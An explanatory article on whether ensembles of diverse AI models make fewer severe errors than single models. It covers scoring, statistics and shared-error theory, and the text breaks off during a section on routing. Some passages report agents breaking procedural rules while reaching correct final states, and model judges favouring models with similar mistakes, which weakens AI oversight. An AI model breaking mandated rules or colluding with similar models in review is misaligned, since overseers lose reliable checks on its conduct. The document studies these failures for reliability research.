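# Do ensembles of diverse AI agents make fewer catastrophic errors than single models?

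## What is being compared and how severe errors are counted

In artificial intelligence, an ensemble combines the outputs of two or more models into a single output or action. People build ensembles in the hope that different models make different mistakes, so that one model's correct answer can offset another's error before anyone acts on it. Whether ensembles prevent mistakes that do serious damage is a separate question from the older one of whether they improve average accuracy, because a system can get more answers right and still make more of the damaging mistakes.

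Most of the models compared are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, code or decisions in reply to a prompt. An agent is a model that takes actions over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a database. A single-model system gets all its outputs and actions from one model, even if it runs that model many times. An ensemble is a group of models or agents, called its members.

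There are five common ways to combine members. They can vote, with the most popular answer becoming the system's answer. The system can abstain, answering only when enough members agree and otherwise giving no answer or passing the decision to a person. One member can review another's draft and correct or block it. Members can debate, reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds. Or they can divide the work, so that one plans, another writes the code and another runs the tests. Unlike the other methods, dividing the work may leave only one member on each step, with no second opinion unless the designer adds one.

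Members of an ensemble can differ in developer, training data, size, prompt, and the tools or documents they can use. These differences do not always make them behave differently. Models from two companies may behave alike because they were trained on much the same web pages, while two copies of one model may disagree a good deal if they are given different documents.

A severe error is one that would do serious harm, by a study's own scale, if someone acted on it. A catastrophic error is a severe error whose harm is very large or impossible to undo. Most experiments count severe errors because catastrophic ones are too rare to appear in a test of a few hundred cases. An error can also arise from the way components work together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that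 presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The action is wrong, although no component seems to have failed when considered alone. In a system of several agents, the handoffs between agents and the rule for merging their outputs can also fail.

### Four baselines

Whether an ensemble makes fewer severe errors than a single model depends on which single model it is compared with. Suppose that models A, B and C each advise on the same 100 medical cases, and the ensemble gives the majority answer. Alone, A makes 4 severe errors, and B and C make 10 each. On 6 cases, B and C make the same severe error and outvote A, which is right. On one more case, A and B make the same severe error and outvote C. Only one model makes each of the remaining errors, so the other two outvote it. The ensemble therefore makes 7 severe errors, fewer than B or C but more than A.

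That beats the average member, which makes 8. It is also nearly twice as many as A makes alone. Two further comparisons matter. Someone could run A several times on each case and take its most common answer, which would remove A's chance slips but none of its settled mistakes. Or someone could spend the ensemble's whole budget on one model, by letting it reason for longer or by buying a larger one. With plausible invented figures for those two, the comparison looks like this:

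| System | Severe errors in 100 cases | What a win over it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble (A, B and C vote) | 7 | |
| Average member | 8 | The ensemble beats picking a member at random |
| Best member (A) | 4 | The ensemble beats knowing which member to pick |
| A, sampled repeatedly | 3 | Different models add something that repetition does not |
| One model on the same budget | 2 | The ensemble is a good use of the money |

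The same ensemble can beat one baseline and fall short of three others. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested voting ensembles that beat the average of a large panel of models but, on average, did worse than their own best members.

To compare an ensemble fairly with its best member, a researcher has to choose that member on one set of cases and run the comparison on another. If the researcher uses the test results to choose it, part of its lead is luck, and the ensemble is compared with a model that nobody could have picked in advance. A buyer also can't rely on general benchmark scores to find the safest model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety of models' medical advice correlated only moderately with two well-known general benchmarks (0.61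 and 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match) and not significantly with several others.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent an agent's results are when it repeats a task. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task scores 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%. If the runs are independent, a majority vote over five of them raises the second agent's accuracy to about 68% but leaves the first agent's unchanged. Correcting mistakes that an agent makes on every run takes a different model, better information or a person, so the case for diversity rests on these mistakes.

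### Scoring severity

The simplest way to count severe errors is to label the possible answers in advance. In a multiple-choice test, a clinician can mark each wrong option as harmless or dangerous, and a severe error is then any case where the model picks a dangerous one. Wind and colleagues did this for radiology questions, marking an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

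Severe errors are harder to count in open-ended advice, because a plan contains many actions and leaves out many others. An error of commission is doing something harmful, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, and an error of omission is failing to do something needed, such as ordering a critical test. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 possible actions across 100 real cases and had three physicians rate whether each was appropriate and how much harm would follow from taking it or leaving it out. They counted an action as severe only if all three physicians did and otherwise downgraded it to moderate, so the severe counts are, if anything, too low. Omissions made up about 77% of the severe errors, and a study that looked only for harmful advice would have missed them.

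Doing nothing is therefore not a safe default. Wu and colleagues included a dummy system that recommends only reassurance, and it made 29 severe errors in the 100 cases. Whether the real models beat it depends on how the errors are counted. The two worst models made about 40 severe errors each, more than the dummy, but several of those errors could fall in one case. By share of cases with at least one severe error, every model did better than the dummy, with about 22% for the worst model and about 29% for the dummy.

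Studies often combine errors of different severity into one score by giving each level a weight. Wu and colleagues add up the weights of all the errors in a case, cap the sum at the weight of one severe error, divide the capped sum by that weight, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the weights are 1 for mild, 3 for moderate and 9 for severe. A case with one moderate error scores 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. A case with one severe error scores 0, and so does a case with four severe errors or three moderate ones. The cap limits how much one very bad case can lower the average, but it also hides whether a case had any severe errors and how many, so the raw count of severe errors is a better measure of catastrophic error.

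The weights matter most when accuracy and severe errors rise or fall together. Suppose an old system answers 200 questions and gets 150 right, with 40 mild errors and 10 severe ones. A new system gets 160 right, with 26 mild errors and 14 severe ones. Accuracy has risen from 75% to 80%, but the severe error rate has also risen, from 5% to 7%. Voting could easily cause this, because it corrects scattered errors, which are mostly mild, but overrules a member that is right when most of the others share a dangerous misconception. The new system makes 14 fewer mild errors and 4 more severe ones, so it is worse if one severe error matters more than 3.5 mild ones, as it usually would in medicine.

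When Wind and colleagues replaced a simple document search with a multi-step one, average accuracy over 34 models rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%. The increase in high-risk errors is only about one and a half questions in 200. Dangerous errors that the models consistently repeated when asked again rose more clearly, from 5.7% to 8.0%.

Abstentions need their own counting rule. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person. That seems right if someone is available to handle it. Suppose an ensemble answers 80 of 100 cases, makes 4 severe errors, and hands over the other 20. Its severe error rate is 5% of the cases it answered or 4% of the cases it received. If 3 of the 20 were urgent and nobody looked at them in time, the total is 7 severe errors, 3 of them omissions.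 A study that leaves abstentions out of the count can make any ensemble look safe if it abstains often enough. The useful figures are therefore severe errors per case received, the share of cases handed over, and the outcomes of those cases.

### Agents and simulated tasks

Besides giving answers, agents change files, send messages and spend money, so two agents with equal success rates can do very different damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

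They measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the breach is. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For harm severity, they take the worst violation in each task that has one and weight it 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how severe it is. Multiplying the violation rate by the average weight gives the risk figure. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But the risk figure is itself an average. In 100 tasks, four low-severity violations give the same figure, 0.01, as one high-severity violation, so the counts at each severity level need to be reported with it.

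Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only a little over that time, far less than accuracy did. But the newest models broke far fewer rules on a customer-service test, and high-severity violations were rare. The single-model baseline therefore keeps improving, and an ensemble's gain over a 2024 model may not hold against a current one.

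In the customer-service test τ-bench, a simulated customer asks for a refund or a new flight, and the agent works on a mock database. No one is harmed, so researchers have to infer an error's severity from evidence the agent leaves in three places.

One way to count errors is to check the final state, as τ-bench does by comparing the database at the end of a run with the state it should be in. This check is easy to run and objective, provided the target is right. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A final-state check also treats all failures alike, so an agent that forgets to cancel a booking scores zero, the same as one that cancels the wrong booking. It also misses harm done on the way to a correct final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right state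 but breaks mandatory rules, and notes that the database can be correct even when the customer has been misinformed.

Researchers can instead check the record of actions against a list of rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) did this for 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had perfect final-state scores. The agent broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). By far the most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which often doesn't affect the outcome. Rule checks find breaches but show little about how serious they are, and they catch only the harms that someone thought to list. Lists of prohibitions also tend to leave out failures to act. The rules that Rabanser and colleagues checked on τ-bench cover unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to pressure, so an agent that refused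 every request would break none of them.

The remaining option is a judge, usually another language model, that reads the whole record and rates the harm. A judge can detect things that no rule mentions and take context into account, but its ratings depend heavily on its instructions. The judge in *HINTBench* (2026) was instructed to lean toward "unsafe" when in doubt, on the grounds that a missed risk is worse than a false alarm. This is sensible for a monitor, but it inflates an error count. The count also depends on how the ratings are weighted. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rate errors from 0 to 10, with instructions that described 6 to 8 as "high" and gave exposure of personal data as an example. When they converted the ratings into weights, they relabelled that band "medium" and gave it half weight.

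A judge's mistakes distort the comparison most when severe errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a severe error, and the judge catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It reports about 29 severe errors, of which about 20 are false. If an ensemble halves the true number to 5, the same judge reports about 24. The measured reduction is about 15% instead of 50%, because the number of false alarms barely changes.

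### Small counts

Even with perfect scoring, a test of ordinary size yields few severe errors. Suppose a single model makes 12 in 100 cases and an ensemble makes 8. That is a third fewer, but it is weak evidence that the ensemble's true rate is lower. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests, runs from about 7% to 20% for the single model and from about 4% to 15% for the ensemble. If the two systems had been tested on different cases, the interval for the difference would run from 12 percentage points in the ensemble's favour to 4 points against it.

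*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both systems the same cases and comparing the results case by case. Different models tend to get the same questions wrong, and pairing removes that shared variation. If the single model fails on 12 cases and the ensemble on 8, with 6 failures in common, the ensemble has fixed 6 errors and added 2. If the two systems were equally good, those 8 changed cases would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. Even with the overlap most favorable to the ensemble, where it fixes 4 errors and adds none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

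The smallest result that is significant at the usual 5% level on this test is six changed cases, all in the same direction. So if a single model makes only five severe errors on a test set, with one run per case, even a flawless ensemble cannot be shown to be better on that set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 12% and 8%, a study needs about 880 cases per system if each system is tested on different cases, or about 380 if they share the same cases with the overlap above.

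Published error bars are also often too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula is unreliable on small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, "95%" intervals captured the true value 92.5% of the time. When a system makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were known to be zero. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives the ranges of 7% to 20% and 4% to 15% above. Standard errors are also too small when related questions are treated as independent. Miller found that allowing for several questions about the same passage could triple the standard error. Repeated runs of a task are related too, so 26 tasks run five times each are not 130 independent tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*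 (2026), a study by Messing estimated that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Even differences in plain accuracy, which is measured with far more data, may not be statistically significant. When *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on a large knowledge test, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not.

An ensemble that makes no severe errors in a test may still make them at a rate too low for the test to detect reliably. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb for surgeons reporting operations with zero complications, and it applies here too. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives close to 3/n when n is above about 30. This "rule of three"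 estimates the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no events, which is 1% after 300 trials and 3% after 100. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that cost a limb or a life, and found upper limits from 0.4% to 12%. For an ensemble with no severe errors on the 26 sound airline tasks of τ-bench, the upper limit would be about 11%, near the top of that range.

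The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. For example, checking the final booking database would find no privacy breaches however many trials were run, because leaking a phone number does not change the database.

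## Why shared errors limit the value of more models

The mathematical case for asking several models instead of one dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published a result about juries. Suppose a group chooses between two answers, one of them right, by majority vote. Each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If 101 members are each right only 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

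The weakest assumption in the case for ensembles is that models err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be dependent even when voters don't influence one another, because the voters may be responding to the same things. Jurors who vote in secret have all heard the same witness, so a convincing lie can mislead them all. Similarly, models from rival companies were trained on many of the same web pages, and in an ensemble they usually get the same prompt and often the same documents.

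Applying the theorem separately to each set of shared circumstances does not save it. Among trials with a convincing liar, for instance, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each juror is wrong more than half the time. The theorem's other condition therefore fails, and a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. This leaves a weaker result, in which a very large group is right when its shared circumstances favor the truth, wrong when they mislead most members, and right half the time when they favor neither answer. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for groups of AI problem-solvers. If shared circumstances make the members less reliable but still better than chance, voting still converges on the truth, only more slowly.

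### Five models with a common blind spot

If five models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions and their errors are independent, exactly three are wrong on 0.81% of questions (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²), and four or five on another 0.05%. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.86% of questions, about a twelfth as often as one model.

Now suppose that all five models fail together on 5% of questions, perhaps because the same outdated fact appears throughout their training text. For each model's total error to stay at 10%, each must also be wrong, independently, on about 5.3% of the remaining questions. The majority is wrong on only 0.13% of those remaining questions, but it is wrong on all of the shared 5%, so its total error is about 5.13%. Voting therefore roughly halves a single model's error, whereas it would divide it by twelve if all errors were independent. Adding two more models with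 the same shared errors would lower the total only to 5.02%, and no number of such models would bring it below 5%.

The remaining errors are also hard to notice. The five models agree on nearly all of them, so someone looking only at the votes would see no reason to check.

### Measuring the overlap

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

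p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability p₁p₂. The excess over that product comes from correlation. In the example, any two models are both wrong on about 5.3% of questions, against 1% under independence. Dividing the excess of 4.3 percentage points by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a correlation of about 0.47.

Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, and their errors needn't overlap at all unless their error rates add up to more than 100%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of one model that is wrong 10% of the time and another that is wrong 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of questions, but the overlap could be as high as 5%. At 5%, the weaker model catches none of the better one's mistakes. The correlation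 between their errors is still only about 0.69, because the weaker model also makes mistakes of its own, so a correlation well below 1 doesn't rule out a complete failure of the check.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of questions. Suppose one is replaced with a more unusual model that is wrong 30% of the time, which cuts the correlation to 0.2. Both are then wrong on 9.7% of questions. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different developers, the correlation fell clearly, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim hardly changed.

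For larger panels, the usual summary is the effective number of votes. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and take the average score of k members with the same error rate p. If the errors are independent, the variance of that average is p(1 − p)/k. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. An independent panel of n members would have variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

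n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The five models in the example provide about 1.7 effective votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand models with this correlation would provide only about 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models judging texts and found that they provided about two effective votes. The formula uses the mean correlation and assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, which held well enough for that panel.

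The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from question to question, so two panels with the same value can differ greatly in how often the majority is wrong.

### The all-wrong rate

Voting and routing, which sends each question to one chosen model, both return an answer that at least one member gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses this to derive a limit on the accuracy of all such methods. If every member is wrong on a question, picking among their answers can't produce a right one, so accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-wrong rate. Picking can therefore improve on the best member's accuracy by at most that member's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. In the five-model example, this maximum gain is 10% − 5%, or 5 percentage points, and majority voting achieves nearly all of it.

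Ensembles usually score much lower than they would if they picked a correct answer whenever any of their models gave one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, almost 8 points above the best single model's score of 90.5%. The majority vote scored 84.3%, about 6 points below the best model.

If every member's answer to a question would do serious damage, any rule that picks one of those answers makes a severe error. The severe error rate of an ensemble that picks this way therefore can't be lower than the rate at which all its members err severely on the same question. A system can do better only by doing something other than picking, such as abstaining or using new information to write a new answer.

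People often use pairwise correlation to judge whether an ensemble is worth building, but Chen proves that for three or more models it doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. A small example makes this concrete. Three models answer 100 yes/no questions. Each is wrong on 10, and any two of them are both wrong on 4. Here are two panels that fit this description:

| | Scattered panel | Clustered panel |
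|---|---|---|
| Questions all three get wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Questions exactly two get wrong | 12 | 0 |
| Questions exactly one gets wrong | 6 | 18 |
| Questions all three get right | 82 | 78 |
| Correlation of each pair | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Majority vote wrong | 12 | 4 |

In the scattered panel, at least one model is always right, so a perfect router would make no errors. But a different pair of models outvotes the correct one each time, and the vote does worse than any single model. In the clustered panel, all the models share 4 errors that no router could avoid, while the vote removes all the others. Pairwise correlations don't distinguish the two panels, and which one is better depends on how the system will combine the answers.

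Even the limit for a very large panel depends on how the correlation arises. The five-model example uses two sharply different kinds of question, whereas *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) lets difficulty vary smoothly. With the same 10% error rate and the same overlap between pairs, the paper's formula gives an error rate for the vote that never falls below about 7%, although the all-wrong rate in this model shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. So an all-wrong rate near zero does not ensure that voting will work.

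### Why separate work produces shared mistakes

Shared training text is an obvious reason for models to fail together, but they would do so even without it. In the early 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. Knight and Leveson soon found the same tendency in an experiment with 27 programs.

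For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. On any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Independence would predict the squared average. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is rarely the case. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an aircraft's control software, which is harder to get right for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in perfect conditions. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too.

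The size of the effect depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee imagine two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected if they were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with a much larger effect, in which one very common input is easy and four rare ones are hard. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Two such programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other has about a 64% chance of failing on the same input.

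Adding versions to a majority vote makes failure less likely on inputs where fewer than half of the possible programs fail, and more likely on inputs where more than half fail. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a vote of five fails there about 68% of the time and a vote of 21 about 83%. The failure rate of a very large system therefore approaches the share of inputs on which most programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. As versions are added, the failure rate can fall and then rise. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions do better than any larger number.

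If no input causes more than half of the programs to fail, voting is on average more reliable than a single program picked at random. This doesn't establish whether voting also beats the best program. The gain can also be far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. In one example, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of them to fail. Getting the system below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

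All of this applies to AI if θ is the share of models that get a question wrong. Models will tend to make the same errors if some questions are harder than others for nearly all of them, even when the models don't copy one another or share a developer.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way and differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a project requires teams to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. The chance that two programs, one written with each method, both fail on the same input is the product of the methods' average failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

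Suppose half of all inputs are arithmetic and half are text. Method A fails on 18% of the arithmetic and 2% of the text, while method B fails on 2% of the arithmetic and 18% of the text, so each fails on 10% overall. Two programs built by method A both fail on 1.64% of inputs. If one program is built by each method, both fail on only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. An ensemble can therefore do better than independence if its methods have opposite weaknesses.

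Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, because measuring it would require many programs built by each method. But they thought it reasonable to expect that different methods always have somewhat different difficulty functions. If so, two equally reliable programs built by different methods fail together less often than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, even when the covariance is positive.

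That last condition matters because a different but much worse second method may fail so often that it also fails on the inputs that are hard for the first. Two programs built by the better method would then be safer. The advantage of different methods is also clearest in a system that fails only when both programs do, such as a pair of emergency shutdown channels, either of which can stop a reactor. With two-out-of-three voting, equally reliable but different methods can do worse than three versions built by one method, or even than a single program. In the scattered panel above, for example, each of the three models is wrong on 10 questions, but the vote is wrong on 12.

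### Slips and misconceptions

A majority vote over repeated runs of one model favors the answer the model gives most often, so it removes random slips but reinforces misconceptions. If the model gets a question wrong on 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is wrong 84% of the time.

Running the same model repeatedly may help little when its answers hardly vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to the error rate for the group the models represented worst.

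A second model helps with a misconception only if it doesn't share it. Yes/no questions hide part of this problem because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. With more options, the wrong models could choose different answers, and the correct answer could win the most votes without a majority. But on the questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some wrong answers are common across models, and a vote among models that share one will select it.

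### Are severe errors more widely shared?

Most measurements of correlation count all errors alike, and the severe ones may overlap much more or much less than the rest.

Littlewood raised the possibility that faults common to several channels of a safety system differ in kind from faults in one channel. If so, making each channel more reliable may mostly remove the individual faults, and common faults will cause a growing share of the remaining failures. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way. The idea is plausible for AI, since developers train and test their models heavily against obviously dangerous advice, and the severe errors that survive may be the ones nobody thought of. Models may also share omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical cases. If nothing in a patient's notes hints at a critical test, every model may leave it out.

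But some severe errors seem to be slips by a single model. If one model misreads a decimal point in a dose, or an agent deletes files from the wrong folder, a second model would probably not make the same mistake on that case. A dangerous option may also be less plausible than a harmless wrong one, so fewer models may choose it.

We can't tell from the overall correlation between two models' errors whether they share severe ones, because severe errors are too small a part of it. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong, and 40 of those are questions they both get wrong. If 10 of each model's errors are severe, the 40 shared errors could include all 10, in which case the second model offers no protection against severe errors, or none of them, in which case the models never make the same severe error. The overall correlation is 0.33 in both cases.

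The only way to find out is to count shared severe errors directly, and there are usually few to count.

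## How often current models fail together

The large studies of shared errors show how far models are from failing independently and which ways of choosing ensemble members reduce the overlap. They count all wrong answers without grading them by severity.

### Pairs of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used results from two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

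They then estimated how much each feature of a pair, such as its accuracy or a shared developer, adds to this agreement. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer adds about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, while the same increase in both models' accuracy adds 5. The link with accuracy is a problem for ensembles, because people usually build them from the best models they can get.

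Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree 65.3% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to each option, not just its final choice.

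Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Similarity matters for review as well as for voting, because when nine models graded other models' written answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

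Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose 2% of the questions in a test have the wrong answer in the key, and every model answers them correctly. Those questions make up 4% of the recorded errors for a model that scores 50%, but 20% for one that scores 90%. Because the models agree on these questions, the comparison counts each one as a shared mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. But that test used small models, and the problem should be worst for the strongest ones.

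### Panels of many models

Overlap in errors between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. Kohli measured shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common label among 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine models 2.18 effective votes.

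All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 items, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

The panel's majority vote was also only about as accurate as its best member, with 72.0% of items right against 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli picked the best model by its scores on these same tests, so luck may account for some of its lead, but probably not for all 6.5 points.

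Many of these items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with the human majority isn't necessarily wrong. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on those clearer items, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap.

Chen tested a much larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including frontier models of mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with no answer options, every model failed the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%).

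Chen compared this with the prediction of a standard statistical model. In that model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all the language models, each language model adds its own random variation, and both follow bell curves. When Chen fitted it to the overlap between pairs, it predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of questions. A version that gives each pair its own correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

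The prediction is exact for two models, because Chen fitted it to pairs, but the gap widens as models are added. A small set of questions that every model gets wrong, like the common blind spot in the earlier five-model example, would produce this pattern. Estimates of joint failure risk based on pairwise correlations will therefore tend to be too low for large ensembles.

All the models failed together on only 17 problems, so a few wrong answer keys would noticeably change the rate, since a wrong key marks every model that answers correctly as wrong. The rate also applies only to this pool of models at one time, and adding a new model that solves some of the 17 problems would lower it.

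### Multiple choice hides joint failures

Chen found joint failures on open-ended tests, including a programming test, but almost none on multiple-choice tests. To find out whether the subject or the format caused the difference, Chen repeated questions from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, without the answer options.

| Test | Questions every model got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
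|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| MATH-Hard, a harder set | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

At least one model was right on each of those 79 questions when they were multiple-choice. Without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and on 10 questions no model was right.

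Guessing accounts for much of this. If 52 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them are wrong is about one in three million. In a large pool, some model will therefore nearly always pick the right option, even if every model is only guessing. Asking the same questions without options exposes the cases where no model can produce the answer.

Chen used a panel of five language models to grade the free-response answers. The graders agreed well, but they could all have made the same mistake about a question and marked every correct answer to it wrong. Chen graded the mathematics tests by program and still found joint failures there, although at less than half the rate.

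The result matters because systems in real use usually have to write a diagnosis, a plan or a command instead of picking one from a list. An ensemble's all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test probably understates how often all its members would fail at these tasks.

### Why routing gained almost nothing

A router could in theory do better than a vote by sending each question to a model that will get it right. Chen tried this with 15 models on a mix of fairly easy tests. The best model was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%, so a perfect router would have beaten the best model by 4.4 percentage points.

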